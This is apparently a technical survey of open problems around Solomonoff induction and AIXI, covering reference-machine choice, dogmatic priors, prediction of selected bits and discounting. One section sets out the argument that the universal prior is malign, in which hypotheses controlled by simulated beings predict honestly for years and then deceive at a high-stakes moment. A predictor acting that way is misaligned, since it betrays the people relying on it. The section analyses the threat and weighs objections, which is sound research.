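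Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how large the constant in the invariance theorem can be. Given an ordinary universal machine U and a string s of a million coin flips, one can build a machine V that prints s if its first input bit is 0, and passes the rest of its input to U if the first bit is 1. V is also universal, because it runs any program for U with a 1 in front. The complexity of s is about a million bits on U and one bit on V. Given random input, U prints s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), and V does so with a probability above 1/2. This is consistent with the theorem, since V needs one extra bit to imitate U, while U needs about a million to imitate V. V looks contrived, but algorithmic information theory makes no distinction between the two machines.

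A forecaster who uses V starts by assigning a probability above one half to the data being s. If the data differ from s, the first mismatch rules out the one-bit program, and all later predictions are the same as U's. The mistake adds one bit of log loss.

Other machines cause bad predictions later. Suppose that V's one-bit program prints a thousand ones and then zeros forever, and that "print ones forever" takes 8 bits on U and so 9 on V. After a thousand ones, if we ignore all other programs, the odds are 256 to 1 that the next symbol is a 0, although the data give no reason to expect one. A designer could add more programs like this, but there can be at most one wrong bet per bit of the true program. To cause a thousand wrong bets on an endless run of ones, the designer has to make the program that prints ones forever at least a thousand bits long.

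Sterkenburg points out that for any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as sequences get longer, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that differ by as much as we like. He adds that for any two universal predictors of this kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. These sequences must be incomputable, since both predictors converge to the truth on computable ones.

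### Müller's search for a natural machine

Hutter suggested the modest goal of listing desirable properties of a universal machine and showing that some machine has them all. He also described the more ambitious goal of finding the single best machine, and cited Müller's approach as a remarkable attempt.

Müller observes that contrived machines are hard to imitate, and turns this into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, and at each step the current machine reads one random bit. A machine that has already read a bit is itself a machine, because it still turns the rest of its input into output. Each machine therefore has two possible successors, one for each value of the bit, and at least one of them is universal. If both are, the walk moves to each with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves to the universal one.

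If the walk spent a stable long-run share μ(U) of its time at each machine U, these shares would form a stationary distribution:

μ(U) = Σ(W) μ(W) · P(W becomes U in one step)

Contrived machines would have small shares because the walk would rarely reach them. The average Σ μ(U) P_U(s), where P_U(s) is the probability that U prints s on random input, would then give s a probability that does not depend on an arbitrary choice of machine.

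Müller proves that no such distribution exists. He constructs a series of universal machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, where Tᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, Tᵢ turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The probability of moving on is 1/2 at T₁, 3/4 at T₂, 7/8 at T₃ and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at T₁ has at least a 28% chance of never returning. If a stationary distribution existed, the walk would be certain to return. Müller compares T₁ to a computer virus, because each machine in the series mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

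Excluding such machines makes a stationary distribution possible. One set that works contains only machines that restart as the same universal machine whenever a certain word appears in the input. But the choice of word and universal machine is again arbitrary.

A second proof explains why the arbitrariness persists. A computable, reversible rule can rename strings, for example by swapping all zeros and ones. If the same rule is applied to every machine's output, any machine that could imitate another before the renaming can still do so with the same program. A stationary distribution over all universal machines would therefore have to give a string the same probability as each of its renamings. Since some rule turns any given string into any other, all strings would be equally probable. There are infinitely many strings, so each would have probability zero, which contradicts the definition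 of the distribution. Changing the walk's transition probabilities does not help if they are also unaffected by renaming. If a smaller set of machines has a stationary distribution, every renamed version of that set has one too, so none of these sets is uniquely natural.

Müller gives a physical interpretation. Two physicists may describe the same state of a box of gas with different strings because one lists the particles' positions first and the other lists their velocities first. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail because of this ambiguity.

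His theorems establish less than that because they apply only to methods that treat all renamings alike. One could object that a rule exchanging the string "0" with a particular million-bit random string is itself complicated, so it should not count as a harmless change of notation. But measuring a rule's complexity requires a reference machine, which is the thing being chosen. This circularity is a more serious obstacle than the failure of one random walk, and work on item 4h has stalled because of it.

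### Averaging over machines

An obvious way to avoid choosing a machine is to average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) does this for a different purpose, to describe ideal learning from a dataset of many sequences. It gives each universal machine a weight and takes the weighted average of the machines' priors. Young proves that if the weights are positive and lower semicomputable, the average is itself an ordinary universal prior. Conversely, every universal prior is such an average. Averaging therefore replaces the arbitrary choice of a machine with an arbitrary choice of weights.

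The averaging does help when many separate sequences come from the same source. Each sequence also changes the machines' weights, and the average excess error per sequence tends to zero. A large dataset can therefore correct poor initial weights, but the bound on the total excess error still depends on those weights.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, keep the machine fixed and study how code length grows with the amount of data. For each statistical model with unknown parameters that meets certain computability conditions, they construct a single program that draws parameter values from the model's prior to ever greater precision while it prints samples. The error in the log probability at step t is at most 1/t². These errors sum to at most π²/6, so the probability the program gives any string of data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability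 under exact Bayesian learning.

They combine this with singular learning theory, which relates how well a model learns to the geometry of its parameter space. For n independent data points and a model that meets the theory's conditions, the result is

−log M(data) ≤ n·Lₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

Here Lₙ is the average loss of the best parameter value. The learning coefficient λ measures the model's effective size and equals half the number of parameters in well-behaved cases. Its multiplicity, m, is another geometric quantity. The reference machine affects only the constant, which includes the length of the model's description.

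For a well-behaved model with ten parameters, λ is 5, and for a million data points λ log₂ n is about 100 bits. If the model's description is 300 bits longer on one machine than on another, the choice of machine still matters more than the λ log₂ n term. With enough data, the bound gives simplicity a meaning that does not depend on the machine, but it does not help with small samples, where the choice of machine matters most.

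### The dogmatic prior

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicts, so the data eventually correct bad prior weights, but an agent learns only about the actions it takes, so its data may never correct them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

Let ξ be a universal mixture of environments and ρ any lower semicomputable environment. If we give ξ a small positive weight and ρ the rest, the result is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some weight. A universal prior can therefore put 99% of its weight on one arbitrary environment.

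Leike and Hutter's milder example, the indifference prior, concerns an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. They define a machine that reads m extra random bits and uses them to decide at each step whether to swap the agent's action for the other one. Averaged over these bits, every sequence of actions has the same consequences, so every policy is optimal. They call the machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits. On such a machine, the usual error bound would also fail to guarantee that a predictor makes fewer than m errors.

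The dogmatic prior is worse. Choose any computable policy π, such as "do nothing". Let ρ be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior is

ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ

where ε is a small positive number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we scale values to the same range.

1. As long as the agent has followed π, ξ and ρ have given the same probability to everything it has seen. Their weights are still ε and 1 − ε, however long the history is.
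2. Continuing with π has the same expected value v under both.
3. Deviating is worth 0 under ρ and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε overall.

AIXI therefore follows π for as long as v is greater than ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent expects a value of 0.02 from doing nothing. It will do nothing, even if pulling a nearby lever would earn the maximum reward at every step. The agent could refute the threat of permanent punishment only by pulling the lever, which the threat stops it from doing. By contrast, a predictor that puts 99% of its weight on a false hypothesis and 1% on ξ loses at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, compared with ξ alone.

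This gives a negative answer to the machine part of item 6d, where Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of its parameters. It also undermines several claims that AIXI is optimal.

A defender could reply that, on a natural machine, "deviation leads to permanent punishment" takes about as many bits to encode as "deviation leads to permanent reward", so the threats and promises should roughly cancel out. This is plausible, but it depends on defining a natural machine, which is the open problem in item 4h. Without a natural machine, a predictor would only make some extra early errors, but an agent may never learn to act well.

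### Convergence on random sequences

We might also choose a machine for how reliably its predictions converge. M is guaranteed to converge to a computable distribution μ only with probability one, so it can still fail on a set of sequences with total probability zero. Item 4i is the question of whether that set can include sequences that look typical of μ.

Per Martin-Löf defined typical, or random, sequences as those that pass every effective statistical test. Equivalently, a sequence is random for μ if M(x)/μ(x) stays below a fixed constant for every beginning x of the sequence. The all-zeros sequence is not random for a fair coin, because μ(x) halves at every step while M(x) stays above a fixed positive value. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes M(x) by at most a constant factor, so it does not affect which sequences are random. The choice of machine could still affect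 whether M's predictions converge on those sequences.

Earlier authors thought they had proved convergence on every random sequence, but Hutter found a gap in the proof. In 2004 he and Andrej Muchnik constructed a universal M that fails to converge on some random sequence, so the gap cannot be closed. They also found predictors that converge on every random sequence, but these are not universal, and the best speed guarantee that Hutter could report for one of them in 2009 was double exponentially worse than M's.

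That left open whether some other universal M would succeed. In 2013 Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence. Since these mixtures are exactly the priors of universal machines, no choice of machine avoids the problem.

Hutter's original question was slightly broader, covering every lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. Young cites a proof by Ian Wood and colleagues that some of these are not universal mixtures. One example assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two possible first symbols. No universal machine can match this, because some of its programs print nothing, so its probabilities for the first symbol sum to less than one. The theorem about mixtures does not by itself cover such cases. The failures hardly matter for prediction in practice, since they have probability zero under μ.

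Item 4j proposes other classes of hypotheses, with randomness defined relative to their mixture. Hutter had found that for coins of unknown bias, convergence holds if the possible biases are densely packed but fails if there are gaps between them. For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 1/4 or 1/2. We can construct a sequence with about 37% heads that both hypotheses predict almost equally well throughout. The sequence then counts as random for both, but the mixture's predictions cannot converge to both 1/4 and 1/2.

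Item 4k concerns M's late errors. The probability that M gives to a wrong symbol at step t is at least about 2^(−K(t)). Hutter asked whether this bound was only a side effect of M's shortfall, and conjectured that it also holds for the normalised prior. A short proof shows that the conjecture is true up to a constant factor.

Let x be the first t − 1 symbols and a any possible next symbol. Consider a machine that reads a program for the number t, runs U on the rest of its input, copies U's first t − 1 output symbols and then prints a. It prints x followed by a with probability at least 2^(−K(t)) M(x). U can imitate this machine at a cost of some constant c bits, so

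M(xa)/M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(t) − c)

Normalisation replaces the denominator M(x) with the sum of M(xb) over all next symbols b. That sum is never larger than M(x), so normalising never lowers a symbol's probability, and the lower bound still holds. The late errors therefore remain after normalisation, although their size depends on the machine through c.

### Is the universal prior malign?

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be malign, meaning that intelligent beings inside some of its hypotheses could manipulate the predictions of anyone who used it. Late errors are central to his argument, which has four premises.

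1. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and in some of those universes intelligent beings evolve and come to control vast resources.
2. Such beings could work out that people elsewhere make important decisions with the universal prior, and they might want to influence those decisions.
3. They could write predictions of other people's data in a place in their own universe that is easy to specify. "Simulate this universe and read out that place" is then a fairly short program for predicting the data.
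4. The total weight of such programs could exceed that of the honest hypothesis, which simulates our universe and reads out the data from where they really occur.

The fourth premise is the most surprising. To use invented numbers, suppose the honest program needs 400 bits for our laws of physics and 600 bits to locate one particular stream of data in our universe. The rival needs 350 bits for its own physics and 50 bits for the easily specified place. The beings must also divide their attention among the many streams they might imitate, but they can ignore any stream that nobody uses for an important decision, so suppose this adds the equivalent of 450 bits instead of 600. The rival then totals 850 bits against the honest program's 1,000, so its weight is 2^150 times larger.

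The beings can predict correctly for years and then give a false prediction when a lot depends on it. Until then, the data can't be used to tell their program from one that always predicts correctly, much as an obedient agent never sees evidence against the threat in the dogmatic prior.

One objection is that the error bound allows at most 1,000 wrong bets if the honest program has 1,000 bits and is always right. But a single error at a critical moment could be enough.

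A better objection is that the beings may be unable to do what the argument requires. They must predict our data almost perfectly using only the resources of their own universe, since any mistake would refute their program. They also need a reason to use those resources on strangers, and groups with different aims might bias the predictions in different ways.

This argument also depends on the reference machine. The honest program could have the most weight on a machine that gives short descriptions of our physics and the location of our data. Whether it does depends on a difference between program lengths that nobody knows how to calculate, and the invariance theorem does not determine the sign of that difference. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that every universal machine is suitable, but it does not show that the prior of a particular machine is malign.

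Cole Wyeth, who researches the theory of AIXI, considers the problem unlikely to matter in practice. Limits on computing time are a good reason to agree with him. The universal prior does not penalize running time, so a program may simulate billions of years of history before it prints its first symbol. A real predictor has limited time for each prediction and could not run such a program.

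## Predicting selected bits, partial patterns and data without an order

Item 4g on Hutter's 2009 list concerns sequences such as 00 11 11 00 11 00 …, where each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and no program can compute the odd-numbered bits. A child would soon notice the repetition and predict the even-numbered bits perfectly, but in 2009 nobody knew whether Solomonoff's predictor would do the same.

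The usual convergence theorem does not answer the question, because it assumes that a computable source generates the whole sequence. Such a source would exist if the odd bits were fair coin flips, since it could flip a coin and write each result twice, and M would then converge with probability one. But the odd bits might instead record which programs halt, or an opponent might choose them to make the predictor fail.

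The flip-and-repeat source gives any particular run of n pairs a probability of 2^(−n). M dominates this source, so its total log loss on those 2n bits is at most n bits plus a constant. This bound covers the odd and even bits together, with no separate limit for the even bits. If M does better than coin-flipping on the odd bits, the bound allows it to lose the difference on the even bits. That difference can grow without limit if the odd bits are partly predictable.

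*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) points out that many practical learning tasks have this form. A program that learns to read handwriting sees an image, then its label, then another image and so on. The labels follow a fairly simple rule, but the images may have no simple or even computable source.

### Why normalisation matters

Lattimore and colleagues describe a partial pattern by a computable function f that reads the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. They prove that if f makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all are correct, the normalised predictor's probability for those bits tends to 1, regardless of the bits on which f abstains. This resolves item 4g positively for the normalised prior.

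The proof compares M(x), the probability that a machine's output begins with x, with m(x), the probability that a machine prints exactly x and stops. m(x) is about 2^(−K(x)).

1. Let x be the history at a point where f correctly predicts the bit b. Some programs print x and then the wrong bit. Since f is computable, we can watch the output of such a program and cut it off at its first disagreement with f. The program then prints one finite string and stops, so M(x followed by the wrong bit) is at most a constant times m of the same string.
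2. Flipping the last bit of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant, so m is about the same for the wrong bit as for the right one.
3. The normalised probability of the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times m(xb)/M(xb).
4. Along every infinite sequence, the ratio m/M tends to zero.

Step 4 is easy to see for an endless run of zeros. M stays above a fixed value because a short program prints zeros forever, but m shrinks because a program that prints exactly n zeros must specify n. The claim is much less obvious for incomputable sequences. Lattimore and colleagues took it from an unpublished note by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which they cited as a private communication. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, state the same result from a copy of the note that Miller gave them. But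 Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version. The main positive result on item 4g therefore rested for fifteen years on a proof that most readers could not check. The result also gave no rate of convergence.

The unnormalised M can fail even on repeated bits because its probabilities for the next bit sum to less than one. Lattimore and colleagues build strings after which almost all of M's probability belongs to programs that print nothing more.

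Suppose we choose a number n, start with an empty string z, and compute rising estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for z followed by some bit passes 2^(−n), we append the other bit to z. Each step rules out a continuation with probability above 2^(−n), so there are fewer than 2^n steps. After the last step, M(z0) and M(z1) are each at most 2^(−n). But a program can carry out the procedure from n alone, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)), which is no smaller than about 1/n². For n = 20, ignoring constants, z has a probability of at least about 1/400 and its two continuations together have at most two in a million, so M gives less than one chance in a thousand that the output continues past z.

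Lattimore and colleagues join such strings end to end, choosing each n large enough to outweigh the number of bits needed to describe the earlier strings. They then write every bit twice. A program that stopped after z now stops after the first bit of a pair, before the even bit. Infinitely often, M gives at least a fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending there, so the probability of the correct even bit does not tend to 1.

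The failure has little practical effect. The probability of the correct bit stays above a fixed positive value, and the ratio of the wrong bit's probability to the correct bit's still tends to zero. Someone who always bets on the likelier bit will therefore eventually stop making mistakes with either version. The result surprised Lattimore and colleagues because the earlier convergence theorems they knew of did not depend on normalisation. The later work on Hempel's ravens found another case where normalisation matters. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think that the failure also occurs for some, but not all, universal semimeasures that do not come from a machine in the usual way.

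The positive theorem requires f to signal when it makes no prediction, at least along the sequence that actually occurs. If f could instead run forever in those cases, it could predict every 1 in a list of which programs halt, by running each program and outputting 1 if it stops. It would never output anything at the zeros. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for functions of this kind, but they left the question open.

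### A game that gives a rate

Bauwens and Kuznetsov replace the unpublished step with a game, which they adapt from Andreev and Kumok. Alice and Bob play on an infinite tree whose nodes are the binary strings, with the empty string at the root.

- Alice puts weights on nodes, up to a total of 1.
- Bob sends one unit of flow down from the root. The flow that leaves a node for its two children cannot exceed the flow that reaches it.
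- Both players may add to what they have placed, but neither may take anything back.
- Alice wins if, along some branch, the sum of (weight/flow)² passes a limit fixed in advance. Bob wins if he can prevent this forever.

The game applies to prediction when Alice's weight at x is the probability M assigns to x followed by a bit that breaks the pattern. These weights total at most 1, because a sequence can break a pattern for the first time only once. Bob's flow is a semimeasure. If he has a computable winning strategy, his flow is lower semicomputable, so M dominates it. M's probability for the correct continuation is then never too small compared with its probability for the wrong bit.

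Bob's difficulty is that he cannot take flow back. If he knew all the weights in advance, he could split the flow at each node in proportion to the weight below each child, and even the plain sum of weight/flow would never exceed 1. Andreev and Kumok give a small example of how Alice can exploit his ignorance. She starts by putting 1/4 on node 0 and 1/4 on node 00. If Bob sends less than half of the flow to node 0, both ratios exceed 1/2 and their sum exceeds 1. If he sends more than half, less than half remains for the other side of the tree, and Alice can put her remaining weight of 1/2 on node 1. (An exact half takes her one more move.)

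Bob wins the squared version by waiting before he adds flow. For each i ≥ 1, he allows a branch to have fewer than i(i + 1)2^i nodes where weight/flow is above 2^(−i). When a branch reaches that number, he sends just enough extra flow down to the last of these nodes to bring one of the ratios back to 2^(−i). An extra flow of δ reaches all i(i + 1)2^i nodes and offsets 2^(−i)δ of Alice's weight at each, for a total of i(i + 1)δ. Since Alice's total weight is at most 1, Bob uses at most 1/(i(i + 1)) of extra flow for level i, and these bounds sum to exactly 1 over all levels.

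The same numbers explain why squaring helps. On any branch, the nodes with ratios between 2^(−i) and 2^(1−i) contribute at most

i(i + 1)2^i × (2^(1−i))² = 4i(i + 1)/2^i

to the sum of squares. Over all i this comes to 32, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov deal separately with the few ratios above 1. Without the squares, level i could contribute 2i(i + 1), and the total would have no limit.

For a pattern that a k-bit program can check, the result is

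Σ (error)² ≤ constant × k⁴ × 2^(2k)

where each error is the normalised probability of the wrong bit, and the sum runs over the bits that the pattern determines. A finite sum forces the errors to zero, so this also proves the 2011 theorem without the unpublished note. It limits the number of wrong bets too. At each wrong bet the error is at least 1/2 and its square at least 1/4, so there are at most four times as many wrong bets as the bound on the sum.

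The bound is exponential in k because Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply dominance to each error separately, so the factor of 2^k appears in every term. The proof for computable sequences applies dominance only once, to the probability of the whole string, which is the product of the probabilities of successive symbols. Taking the logarithm then turns the factor of 2^k into k. That approach doesn't work here because the predictable bits are scattered among unpredictable ones.

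Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for much more. They suggested that the plain errors might sum to at most a constant times the complexity of f. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this is false, using Alice's side of the game. Andreev and Kumok had already proved that the ratios m(x)/M(x) can have an infinite sum along a single sequence. By estimating how long Alice's strategy takes, Bauwens and Kuznetsov find strings of length N on which the plain errors add up to at least a constant times

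log N/(log log N)²

Their proof uses the pattern "every even bit is 0", and they note that repeated bits would also work. Item 4g's example therefore has no finite bound on the total error. The growth is extremely slow, though. If we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2, the expression is about 1 for a million bits and about 10 for 2^1000 bits. Their upper bound on the plain sum also grows slowly with N, at slightly more than (log N)², but it still has a factor of 2^k.

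### Simple labels for complicated inputs

Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate online classification with films. A learner receives a video file, predicts whether the film is in black and white or in colour, and is then told the answer. The rule should be easy to learn, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex, and it is unclear what "realistic" means.

The usual bound on M's errors depends on the complexity of the source of the whole sequence, including the films. Suppose the rule takes 200 bits to describe and a source of realistic films takes a billion. The bound is then proportional to the billion, even though the learner doesn't need to predict the films.

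Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a bound that depends only on the rule. If a k-bit program computes the labels within some fixed computable time limit, then

Σ (error on labels)² ≤ constant × k³ × (log k)⁴

for every possible series of films. The time limit can be as generous as one likes, but a more generous limit may make the constant larger.

Because of the time limit, a program can list all the candidate classifiers of up to k bits and give a default answer whenever one runs too long. Bob can then prepare for all of them at once, so his strategy no longer depends on which one is correct. Describing the strategy therefore takes about 2 log k bits instead of k, which removes the factor of 2^k that came from dominance.

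Bob must still win against about 2^k patterns. For this, Bauwens and Kuznetsov borrow from the halving algorithm, which predicts by majority vote among the classifiers that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 classifiers, one of which is always right, the algorithm makes at most ten mistakes. Similarly, Bauwens and Kuznetsov divide the tree into k regions by repeatedly following the majority, and Bob plays a separate copy of the game in each. A vote makes sense only if all the candidates predict at the same places. Classifiers always do, because each label follows its input, but two general patterns may determine bits at different places.

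The table compares how the bounds grow, ignoring constants. The first bound is on the plain errors, and the other two are on the squared errors.

| Program length k | Whole sequence computable: k ln 2 | General pattern: k⁴ × 2^(2k) | Time-bounded classifier: k³ × (log₂ k)⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^5 |
| 20 | 14 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 2.8 × 10^6 |
| 40 | 28 | 3.1 × 10^30 | 5.1 × 10^7 |

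The individual values mean little, since nobody has worked out the constants, but doubling k from 20 to 40 multiplies the classifier bound by about 18 and the general bound by about 18 trillion. Both are upper bounds, so M may do far better on general patterns than the general bound guarantees. It is an open question whether a polynomial bound holds for general patterns.

Classifiers also have trouble with plain errors. Even if the correct label is always 0, some series of inputs make M's total error on the labels as large as one likes, because M assigns probabilities to the inputs too. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that an online semimeasure avoids this. It assigns probabilities only to the labels, and a new input leaves the probability of the history unchanged. The label probabilities then multiply as they do for a computable sequence, and the plain errors sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

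AIXI's model of its environment has this form, with the agent's actions as the inputs, but AIXI still has to predict its observations. If its camera shows an endless series of complicated pictures unrelated to its rewards, it has to model those pictures too. Item 5i is the question of how well it would cope.

Hutter calls information irrelevant if it is statistically independent of future observations and rewards. He considered it easy to see that irrelevant noise from a computable source does not harm Solomonoff prediction, and thought this probably carries over to AIXI. The results on selected bits extend the claim about prediction to inputs without a computable source. If a computable rule determines each reward from the history before it, the normalised predictor learns the rewards however complicated the observations are.

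Item 5i remains open for AIXI itself. An agent must compare possible actions, but a bound on errors along the actual history does not cover the histories that other actions would have produced. Hutter has also tried a different approach, in which the agent learns a compact set of states and discards the rest of its input.

### When the order means nothing

Everything so far assumes that the data come in a meaningful order. A folder of photographs or a set of medical records usually has no such order, and each obvious way to turn a set into a sequence causes problems.

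Sorting the items of a set so that a sequence predictor can handle them fails when a new item belongs before the end. Suppose the set so far is ape, cow and emu, in alphabetical order, and the next item is "bee". It belongs between ape and cow, but the predictor can only add to the end. Having learned that the words are in alphabetical order, it would give "bee" almost no probability.

Keeping the items in whatever order they happen to be in can distort M's predictions. If the folder lists all the cats before the dogs, M will learn to predict another dog, although the next photograph is as likely to show a cat. Recording an arbitrary order also uses bits that carry no information about the set. A thousand different items have 1,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 8,500 bits.

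Averaging over all orders removes this dependence, but the resulting distributions for different amounts of data contradict one another, so they do not define a single predictor. For example, if a source writes one a and then b forever, the first symbol is certainly a when there is only one symbol. With two symbols, the average gives ab and ba a probability of 1/2 each, so the first symbol is a with probability 1/2. With three symbols, that probability is 1/3.

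Solomonoff's treatment of unordered data avoids the contradiction by taking the mixture over distributions for single items:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ(ρ) 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x₁) ρ(x₂) … ρ(xₙ)

Each ρ is a probability distribution over items. The product does not depend on the order of its factors, and each new item adds a factor. For pairs of questions and answers, ρ(xᵢ) becomes ρ(answer | question), so the formula, like an online semimeasure, assigns no probability to the questions. If a k-bit ρ always gives the right label for a film, the total log loss on the labels is at most k bits, by dominance. However, the formula assumes that the items are independent once ρ is fixed. It cannot account for changes in the right answers over time unless the date is part of the question.

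Statisticians often define useful estimators with a separate distribution qₙ for each amount of data n, rather than with a mixture like this. These distributions may be inconsistent with one another, as the averaged distributions are. In *Offline to Online Conversion*, Hutter (2014) asks how to turn them into a single predictor whose log loss is never much worse than that of qₙ.

Some order-free estimators produce distributions that agree across sequence lengths without any adjustment. One example gives every possible set of symbol counts for length n the same probability, then divides that probability equally among the sequences with those counts. The resulting predictor is Laplace's rule.

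Adding one more layer makes the distributions for different n inconsistent. We first choose, uniformly, how many symbols occur once, how many occur twice and so on, then which symbols these are, and then their order. If we rescale the predictions at each step to sum to one, we get almost exactly the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing suggested to I. J. Good in 1941. But if the supply of symbols is unlimited, the rescaling on the sequence 1 2 2 3 3 3 4 4 4 4 … adds about one bit of log loss per symbol.

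Hutter shows that a mixture always does better than this in the worst case. Each qₛ is extended to sequences of every length, for example with uniform guesses after step s, and has weight 1/((s + 1)(s + 2)) in the mixture. By dominance, the mixture's extra log loss on n symbols is at most log₂((n + 1)(n + 2)), or about 20 bits for a thousand symbols.

This shows that a good predictor exists, but it may be too slow to run. Hutter's algorithm for the mixture takes double-exponential time. He also constructs distributions that a program can compute in time proportional to n⁴ but for which no polynomial-time predictor does as well as the mixture. For each n, his distribution gives probability 1 to a single random-looking string, so predicting the beginning of a very long string requires knowing that string. Such distributions are contrived, and practical estimators may be much easier to convert.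 Hutter leaves open whether a fast predictor always exists if one accepts a larger extra loss, such as √n.

### Simple pockets in a complex world

Wyeth asks a broader version of item 4g. Would a universal predictor quickly learn a simple part of the world, such as a computer running a video game, even if most of the world is too complex to model?

If the game is deterministic and the history determines where its output appears, that output is a computable pattern, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorem applies. The normalised predictor therefore learns the game, but for a 1,000-bit program the bound is over 2^2000, so it does not show that the predictor learns quickly. A game whose pixels always appear at known places should be easier. Bauwens and Kuznetsov state their polynomial bound only for classifiers, but the majority-vote argument seems to need only a time limit and candidates that all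 predict at the same places, so a polynomial bound should hold here too.

A game with dice is harder to analyse because the pattern determines probabilities instead of bits, and both convergence proofs rely on detecting the exact point where a sequence breaks the pattern. Lattimore and colleagues listed this case as open in 2011, and the new theorems do not cover it.

Wyeth also asks whether the predictor would first find simple large-scale structure and treat the complicated details as noise, much as a physicist describes a gas by its temperature and pressure. Bounds on total error are not enough to answer this, because the answer depends on which hypotheses have most of the weight while the predictor is still learning.

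## How far ahead should the agent look?

AIXI adds up its future rewards, and over an infinite future the sum is usually infinite. An agent that earns 1 at every step and an agent that earns 1 at every tenth step both total infinity, so comparing their totals does not show which did better. The formula for AIXI avoids this by fixing a lifetime of m steps. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's article on AIXI, calls this horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. Even so, the item on this choice, 6d, came last for importance on the 2009 list.

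### Putting off the reward

Suppose an agent can press a button once in its life. Pressing at step t earns a single reward of t/(t + 1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 99. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) and *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) use examples like this to test the obvious ways of limiting the horizon.

With a fixed lifetime of m steps, the agent presses at step m. This is sensible, but the designer has to know m in advance, and people often decide how long to run a system after seeing how well it works. Making m ever larger doesn't help, because the agent then presses later and, in the limit, never presses.

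The window can also move with the agent, as in a chess program that always searches the same number of moves ahead. Suppose it covers the current step and the next one. At step 1 the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. Because it always plans to press at the next step, it never presses. Lattimore and Hutter think such failures are rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward delay like this.

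Any finite number of rewards adds nothing to the average reward per step over an infinite future, so a button that gives a single reward is worth nothing whenever the agent presses it. If pressing the button at step t instead gave a reward of t/(t + 1) at every step from then on, pressing one step later would always give a better average, and an agent that kept waiting would get zero. The average may also not converge. If the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, the average so far keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

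### Discount functions and effective horizons

A discount function gives the reward r(t) at each step a weight γ(t) of zero or more, and the weights have a finite sum. The tail sum Γ(t) = γ(t) + γ(t + 1) + … is the weight still to come at step t. The agent maximises the expected value of

V(t) = [γ(t) r(t) + γ(t + 1) r(t + 1) + …] / Γ(t)

which lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps h for which Γ(t + h) is at most a small fraction ε of Γ(t). Hutter sets ε at 1/2, and Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), leaves it open.

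The usual choice is geometric discounting, such as γ(t) = 0.99^t. The fraction of the weight left after h steps is then 0.99^h, which first drops below 1% at h = 459, however old the agent is. Another choice is the quadratic weights γ(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)). Since each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), the terms of the tail sum cancel and leave Γ(t) = 1/t. The fraction left after h steps is now t/(t + h), which reaches 1% at h = 99t, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

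| Weight of step t | Tail sum Γ(t) | Horizon for half the weight | Horizon for 99% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | half the remaining life | 99% of the remaining life |
| 0.99^t | 100 × 0.99^t | 69 | 459 |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1/t | t | 99t |
| 1/(t (ln t)²) | about 1/ln t | about t² | about t^100 |

The weights change what the agent does. With the single-reward button, the geometric agent presses at step 9 or 10, which are equally good, while the quadratic agent presses immediately for a reward of 1/2. So Hutter's expectation in item 6d that AIXI essentially doesn't depend on its parameters fails for the horizon too.

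Hutter's complaint about geometric discounting is that for every bounded horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. A bounded horizon also limits how much the agent explores. Faced with two slot machines, it may settle on the worse one forever, because testing the other costs something now and the possible gain within the horizon is too small to make up for it. (How much exploring an optimal agent has to do is a question about asymptotic optimality.)

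### Preferences that change with age

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. A discount function that depends on delay can produce this reversal. One example is the weight 1/(1 + delay), applied to a choice between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that comes one step later.

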